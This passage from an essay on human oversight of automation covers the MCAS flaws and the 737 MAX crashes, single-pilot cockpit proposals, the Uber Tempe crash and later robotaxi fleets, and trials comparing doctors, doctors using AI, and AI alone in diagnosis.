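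If a false activation may happen once in 100,000 flight hours and a crash no more than once in a billion, then by a rough calculation the crew has to save the plane in at least 9,999 of every 10,000 false activations. Boeing had nowhere near enough evidence to support a success rate of 99.99%.

The simulator tests also left out most of what a crew would experience when a sensor failed. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the failed sensor itself, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time.

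In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. A third said that a related concern, repeated activation, was not a safety matter, but conceded that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might gradually end up with the plane badly out of trim. Participants in a review meeting decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later said its experts had expected crews to manage with well-understood techniques. The engineers had found a defeater, a reason to doubt the safety argument, and their colleagues answered it with the untested claim that pilots would cope.

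### What the crews faced

A different crew had flown the Lion Air plane with the same fault on the flight before the crash. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. As the plane lifted off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for the rest of the flight. The two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They countered it several times before they noticed that the plane was trimming itself. The captain cut power to the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and cut it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

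The crew of flight 610 faced the same warnings the next day. The first officer asked air traffic control for the plane's altitude and later its speed, because the crew could not trust their own instruments. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the pilots trimmed it back up, and MCAS acted again about five seconds later. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, though nobody had told them it would. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS acted more than twenty times in six minutes. The crew trimmed against it each time, but not fully on the last few occasions, and they never used the cutout switches. The plane dived into the sea 13 minutes after take-off.

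On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, a general caution alert came on, and the instruments gave conflicting readings. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it stopped, some twelve seconds after it had started. He countered only part of the movement, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. He fully countered the second movement, but the nose was still too heavy. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the FAA had told crews to do after the first crash.

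With the motor off, the pilots had to keep pulling on the column and could trim only with the hand wheel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that this wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabiliser moves further from its proper position. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so they had probably turned the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

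### The case against the crews

The airline and its pilots bear some of the blame for the first crash. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the first officer took four minutes to find the right checklist because he did not know the steps he should have memorised. He had more than 4,000 hours on the 737, but instructors had recorded similar weaknesses during his training. The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely.

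Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, examined both the crew's training and Boeing's assumptions in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) and listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. Karmini and Mason's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) describes a combination of faulty design, inadequate training and poor maintenance, and notes that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned.

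The safety assessment had to hold for any crew an airline was likely to put in the cockpit, including a weak one. Poor training may well explain why one Lion Air crew survived and the next did not, but it does not excuse the assessment. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect them. When a manufacturer relies on pilots and then blames them for not meeting a standard it never tested, the pilots are in much the same position as a safety driver blamed for a driverless car's crash.

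In this argument, the pilots never supplied C, the ability to pick out a runaway stabiliser among several alarms and deal with it within seconds. They could fly a plane with that fault and, unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, need not have lost any skill, but Boeing never tested whether ordinary crews could identify and handle it under those conditions.

### What changed in certification

The NTSB and the Joint Authorities Technical Review could recommend changes but not impose them. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing redo its assessments to account for every alarm that might accompany a fault, and to apply the same requirement to all other airliners certified in the United States. It also asked for validated methods of testing how pilots respond, and for cockpit systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted manufacturers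 to justify a response time for each fault under realistic conditions, and wanted test pilots to wait that long before acting. They also wanted designers to remove hazards where possible instead of relying on the crew.

The changes to the MAX mostly reduced what the pilots had to do. The FAA's review (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing rewrote the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle rises too high, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Pilots now practise for MCAS faults in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had long tried to avoid. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. This requirement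 would have covered MCAS, but disclosing a system does not show how quickly a crew will respond.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have meanwhile proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. This could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. European rules require two pilots on any jet airliner, though one may already take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether extended minimum-crew operations could be as safe as normal flying.

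Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. Their main concerns were what the second pilot does for the first:

- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulator study. Colleagues can spot sweating, closing eyes or strange actions, and can ask what is wrong. Cameras and heart monitors are less accurate. Software that looks for illogical inputs is little use in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for a long time.
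- A second pilot cross-checks the first one's decisions. An aircraft system might check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no adequate substitute for the rest.
- A pilot who has just woken may be groggy for up to 35 minutes. In the simulator, pilots found it hard to follow a rule that the sleeper should recover before helping, especially if the sleeper was the captain.

The trial procedure also left one pilot alone and strapped in for 150 minutes, although healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

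This is a better capability claim than Boeing's, because Rutten and colleagues say what the person does and, for incapacitation, how well a machine would have to do it. But the claim is limited, because the manufacturers did not give them details of some planned systems and they could not judge how well those would work. They conclude that nobody has shown the arrangement to be safe enough, which leaves open whether better equipment could make it so.

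The pilots' unions go further. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation body that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one. It doubts that the risks "could ever be effectively addressed". The unions have jobs to protect. The study supports their claim about present technology, but does not show that the problem will remain unsolved. The European Cockpit Association, another pilots' group, told FLYER that the idea of removing a pilot had stalled for the time being.

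EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). After the study, it suspended its research on single-pilot flying, according to *EASA suspends research on single-pilot operations* (Dharma, 2025). European airliners therefore still fly with two pilots in 2026, and manufacturers still have to show that a machine can do the second pilot's job.

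## Driverless cars: from the safety driver to no driver

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers would take over work that people could reduce to rules, and gave driving in traffic as an example of work that would resist automation. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming cars, because the driver takes in so much at once. Karen Levy (2021), in *RoboTruckers*, describes an earlier paper that Frank Levy and Murnane wrote with David Autor, which treated truck driving as safe from automation because drivers constantly meet new situations. That paper quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill.

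At first the economists seemed to be right. In March 2004 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one covered about 7 of 142 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and by 2010 Google was testing cars in ordinary California traffic. Engineers had trained software on large numbers of examples instead of writing down the rules for a left turn, so the economists may have been right that such rules were hard to write but wrong about whether machines could drive. Daniel Susskind, another economist, cites their view as an example of underestimating technology.

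A car that copes with most traffic still makes mistakes that could hurt people, so developers put a safety driver behind the wheel, a human on the loop who watched the road and took over when the software failed.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's software, with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

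| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and starts a one-second wait | |
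| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company knew that people did this, because its training course for safety drivers used motorised dummies to imitate such pedestrians.

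Uber added the one-second wait deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Whenever a hazard required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited a second without alerting the safety driver, who was supposed to have noticed the hazard already. After the wait, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

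That second mattered because the car had only about 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency. Police tests at the site found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, which by a rough calculation would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. If it had braked fully straight away, it would probably have hit Herzberg slowly, if at all. Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

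Uber had removed another safeguard a few months earlier. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and assigned the task to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB pointed out that the second employee, though assigned only to take notes, could also spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention.

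Vasquez was not paying attention. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to brake.

Uber could have found this out from the camera that filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers using phones, mostly by checking after someone reported a problem. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, and Uber had given her a performance award. The NTSB cited research showing that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. Bainbridge had made the same point about monitoring a chemical plant.

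The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require companies testing self-driving cars to submit safety reports, and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test and to include a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers. By then, Uber had brought back the second employee, installed cameras that alerted drivers who looked away, and removed the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation, its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

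### The moral crumple zone

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, as Fortune (2019) reported. The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the decision about charges to another county. In a letter, that county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she did not explain this conclusion. Polk also recommended in the letter that police find out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

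Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

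*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash to illustrate an idea that predates it. A person with little control over a system absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because their instruments had misled them about the water level, but newspapers reported a human error.

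Elish does not think that operators always take the blame when automated systems fail. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. Its operators could not have known about the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Blame is more likely to fall on the operator when an accident makes the news at once and the operator seems to have been in charge. The Tempe crash fits this description. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charging the driver.

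Vasquez is still an awkward example, because she did have some control. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. She did not need to, since two seconds of looking at the road would probably have been enough. But Uber made her attention the main protection in an emergency, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and hardly checked whether she was watching. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one to face criminal charges.

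The crash also shows two ways the argument for a human role can fail. Uber relied on a safety driver who did not stay alert, and it removed a person whose help the software still needed.

### Removing the driver

A developer can improve supervision, as Uber did, or try to do without it. According to Elish, Google's self-driving project chose to do without it after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person. Its successor, Waymo, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

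By September 2026, Waymo's service was open in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day.

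Tesla started later, carrying its first robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that these monitors were being removed, but the whole Austin fleet seems to have run without them only from about August (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In September Tesla announced that its cars had driven a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Its new Cybercab has no steering wheel, so nobody inside could take over.

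### How the cars compare with human drivers

Most of the evidence on safety concerns Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, and an insurance study by Di Lillo and colleagues. Kusano and colleagues found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in their second study, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of a larger insurance study.

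| Driverless miles | Comparison group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Human drivers' crash rates | 55% in crashes reported to police; 80% in crashes with any reported injury |
| 56.7 million | Human drivers' crash rates | 85% in crashes with serious injury or death |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, all drivers | 88% for property damage; 92% for injury |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, newer cars with driver assistance | 86% for property damage; 90% for injury |

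The reduction is smaller for minor crashes, perhaps because software can do little to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind. Elish suggests that the cars may help cause these crashes by driving so cautiously that they surprise the people following them.

Waymo's involvement is a reason for caution, although the crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. People often fail to report small crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are and would have biased the comparison against Waymo, but Kusano and colleagues corrected for this in the first study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types once a crash has occurred. Its results are consistent with the large reductions that Kusano and colleagues found in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

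Critics can also object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people in old cars and people who are drunk. The comparison with newer cars addresses the concern about old cars, but the objection about drunk drivers still holds, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, careful driver.

They also do not settle the question of deaths. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025. At the American rate of roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about two deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would still have about a one in eight chance of having none. City streets also differ from the roads in the national average, and Waymo is now expanding well beyond the four metropolitan areas where it built its record.

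Waymo's results provide little evidence about Tesla's safety, and Tesla's million miles are far too few to measure serious injuries. In the newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, uses federal reports to argue that the company's robotaxi crashes have recently grown faster than its robotaxi mileage.

All these studies compare software with ordinary drivers. Measuring what a safety driver adds would require comparing the same software with and without one. Chen and Shladover (2024) included both supervised and driverless cars in a study of San Francisco, but companies tend to supervise the software they trust least, so a simple difference in crash rates would not isolate the safety driver's effect. A safety driver may still catch a few errors for Waymo, but the case for needing one is much weaker than it was for Uber in 2018.

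### The people who still help

Driverless cars still get help from people. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane, it can send a question to a remote worker, who views its camera feeds and answers or suggests a route. The software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. Some companies also let remote staff steer. Motorhead counted five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and took them as evidence against Tesla's claim that its cars drive themselves.

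Companies publish little about how often their cars need remote help. In 2023 the head of Cruise, a Waymo rival that General Motors has since closed, said its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's safety chief confirmed that some of its remote workers were in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey pressed robotaxi companies about where these workers were, what qualifications they had and how often cars needed them. Waymo answered that about 70 were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars.

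That is one worker for every 43 cars. If each worker helps one car at a time and the whole fleet is out, the average car can be getting help at most about 2.3% of the time. These workers therefore cannot watch the road for each car, as Vasquez was supposed to, and a worker on another continent cannot answer a car's question in time when a pedestrian is a second away. The software has to handle emergencies alone, and the workers help when the car can wait.

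Waiting for a remote worker's answer can also cause trouble. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software could treat them as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many cars sent requests at once that answers came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A safety case that relies on remote workers has to allow for such surges, because a single event can make every car need help at once, even if each car rarely needs it on an ordinary day.

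### Making the company answer

When a car has no driver to charge, the authorities have to pursue the company. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit. The company later admitted filing a false report about the crash and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and no remote worker was blamed.

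Ordinary traffic law took longer to change. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, officers can instead issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice carries no fine of its own, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or withdraw a company's permit.

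Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the change more systematically. A company, usually the manufacturer, must answer for how each authorised self-driving car drives. The car must be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how the car drives itself. If there is no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Companies that hide safety problems from the regulator commit a crime, and a manager they must nominate can also face prosecution. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

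These laws show that accountability does not require a person at the controls. A legislature can avoid a responsibility gap by deciding in advance who will answer for a crash. But the laws do not show that accountability can do without people altogether. Companies can be fined, but only people can feel guilt or go to prison, and half a million dollars is a small sum to General Motors. Still, the people who now have to answer can do more to prevent a crash than a safety driver could. A manager at Uber could have turned the automatic braking back on or put a second employee back in the car, while Vasquez could only have watched the road.

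Cars that drive themselves part of the time still rely on a human backup. Under the British Act, such a car can signal the user-in-charge to take over, and that person becomes responsible for the driving again once a set warning period has passed. Safety then depends on whether ordinary people can be ready in time after an hour of looking at something else. Boeing assumed, without testing, that its pilots would respond within four seconds. A regulator who also set the warning period without testing it would make the user-in-charge another moral crumple zone.

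## Medicine: the doctor who makes the final decision

Doctors use software to find tumours on scans and polyps during colonoscopies, and to suggest likely diagnoses from a patient's notes. A doctor nearly always makes the final decision, with the software's output as advice. Regulators, professional bodies and legislators have all written this rule down, though not always for the same reason.

The US Food and Drug Administration clears most radiology software as an aid to a radiologist, who still has to read the image. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. In those cases the doctor's presence takes the place of evidence that the software works.

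The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians wants it kept to a supportive role. Both defend this on safety grounds, saying it will "ensure maximum benefit and minimum harm to patients", according to Advisory Board (2026), a health-care research company. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them.

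California has made the rule law for decisions about whether care is medically necessary. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other health professional may make them, as DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) explains. On a California State Senate page, the bill's author presents it as a rule about insurers that deny, delay or change care. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the bill. The legislature's analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), grants that AI can make decisions with an accuracy that "vastly exceeds human capabilities", but supports the rule because AI can absorb bias from its training data and nobody may be able to tell how it reached an answer. California's rule therefore doesn't depend on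 doctors being more accurate than AI, as the AMA's position mostly does.

### Doctors with the model, and the model alone

If the doctor is a safeguard, a doctor using the software should do better than the software by itself. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this incidentally in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to the doctors' scores. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, and it scored higher than both groups.

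One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use the model, since they had no training and the researchers had refined their own prompt. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that problem in *From tool to teammate*. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then to describe where the two agreed and disagreed and to criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering, while 43 answered first and could then revise.

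| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (mean score) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |

The better arrangement helped the doctors a great deal, but they still scored slightly below the model, by a margin that could easily be chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another trial by Goh's group, on treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 took longer but did better than doctors without it, and again they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Later trials have therefore found that AI helps doctors, contrary to the earlier finding, but they have not shown that doctors improve on what the AI does alone.

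Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model's opinion was not really independent. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but 3% of the time when the model did. The model apparently adjusted its answer to what the doctor had typed in. A hospital that lets the model see the doctor's answer first may therefore lose much of the benefit of a second opinion.

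Written cases overstate a model's ability because somebody has already picked out the findings that matter. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Science*, therefore included the records of 76 emergency patients. At triage, when doctors know least about a patient, the model's diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for two experienced physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) that the model works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The model was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and GPT-4 is older, so these results probably understate what machines can now do.

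But the model read only text. Patients may still need a doctor to examine them and notice signs that nobody has typed in yet, such as grey, sweating skin. A hospital could keep a doctor for that job without needing one to approve diagnoses.

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published an essay in *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that rejects the view that the best care will come from doctors using AI. They expect AI working alone to be ready for some medical reasoning tasks by 2030, and they warn that keeping a person in the loop may make results worse. Two of them have money at stake, because Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai. The AMA, which speaks for doctors, has an interest on the other side. The physician Sumant Ranji commented on the essay that medicine's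 long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution. His caution is reasonable, because none of these trials measured whether patients recovered sooner or lived longer.

### When the advice is wrong

A doctor who adds little on average might still catch the machine's worst mistakes. To test this, researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and gave them suggestions that were presented as coming from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms.

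| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors and departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions. By the threshold worked out earlier for reviewers, they would have improved on a real system's accuracy only if it erred more than about 28% of the time. This test is harsh, because neighbouring ratings often differ little and no group rated the same images without suggestions. Sánchez (2026) covers this experiment in a review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, and cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

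Other experiments did have a comparison group. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their notes and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI and about 62% of the time with a deliberately biased model. According to *AI Consilium*, showing them which parts of the image the model had relied on did not remove the effect. In a trial described in the newsletter of the physician Bhargav Patel, doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT. They did not have to look at its advice or follow it. Doctors whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%, while those who received advice without those errors averaged 84.9%.

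Doctors who have to answer for the result are usually expected to check more carefully. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly divided 96 Chinese doctors into four groups, who diagnosed ten written cases with advice from a more recent model, GPT-5.2. Doctors who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, compared with 59.2% for those who read no such statement. A third group, whom the software reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI, got 71.7%. The groups were small, and a statement on a screen is less frightening than a lawsuit. Still, the result suggests that accountability improves accuracy only if something directs the doctor's attention to the right case at the right moment. It is the best evidence here that a hospital can make doctors better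 at reviewing AI advice.

### Whether the skill survives

Even a doctor who can catch the machine's errors today may lose that ability by relying on the machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines video of the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyze the same video and draw a box around anything suspicious. Doctors judge each other by their adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma.

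*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

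The authors list many reasons for doubt. The patients in the two periods were different people, and nobody had recorded why more than a third of them needed a colonoscopy. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Detection may have fallen because doctors were rushed or because patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas. Detection with the software on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%. If the software helps at all, this suggests the later patients had fewer adenomas, although the authors read it as a sign that the software only partly made up for lost skill. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy did not change.

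In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the word "deskilling". They argued that doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may put their effort into exposing more of the bowel wall, a change the letter called "skill reallocation". They considered this dangerous only if a hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or misleading. They wanted hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI and to schedule practice with it switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

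Two later studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The statistical interval just excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate. But the software had not raised these doctors' detection rate either, so perhaps they never relied on it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, and after adjustment their rate returned to its starting level once the software was removed. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which covered three years at one hospital, also found no decline,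 according to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The editorial notes that developers of the software were on the research team.

Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore unproven, and the Polish result may well be an accident of timing. This offers little reassurance about doctors who only approve a machine's conclusions. They get far less practice than a colonoscopist using the software, who still steers the instrument and looks at every centimetre of the bowel, and their role is closer to that of Bainbridge's plant operator.

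### Tasks without a doctor

Regulators have let software decide alone in a few cases. The first was screening for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that reads photographs of the eye in an ordinary clinic and either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. The FDA based its decision on a prospective trial in 900 people with diabetes. Sánchez reports that the system found 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met targets the company and the FDA had set beforehand.

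The system therefore misses about one case in eight. The FDA could accept this because the disease usually develops slowly, so the next yearly test offers another chance to find it, and because many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. The authorisation covers only adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The manufacturer accepts liability for the system's errors and carries malpractice insurance. The AMA had no objection in principle, and its 2019 policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept this liability.

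Chest X-rays followed in Europe in 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for ChestLink, which writes the final report on X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. A hospital first runs it on old images, then under supervision, and only then lets it report alone. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. Because it was so cautious, it could have cleared only 7.8% of all the X-rays by itself. If it wrongly clears an X-ray, the patient can sue the manufacturer under product liability law, or the hospital for relying on it carelessly. A revised EU directive makes clear that software counts as a product, but it applies only to products sold after 9 December 2026.

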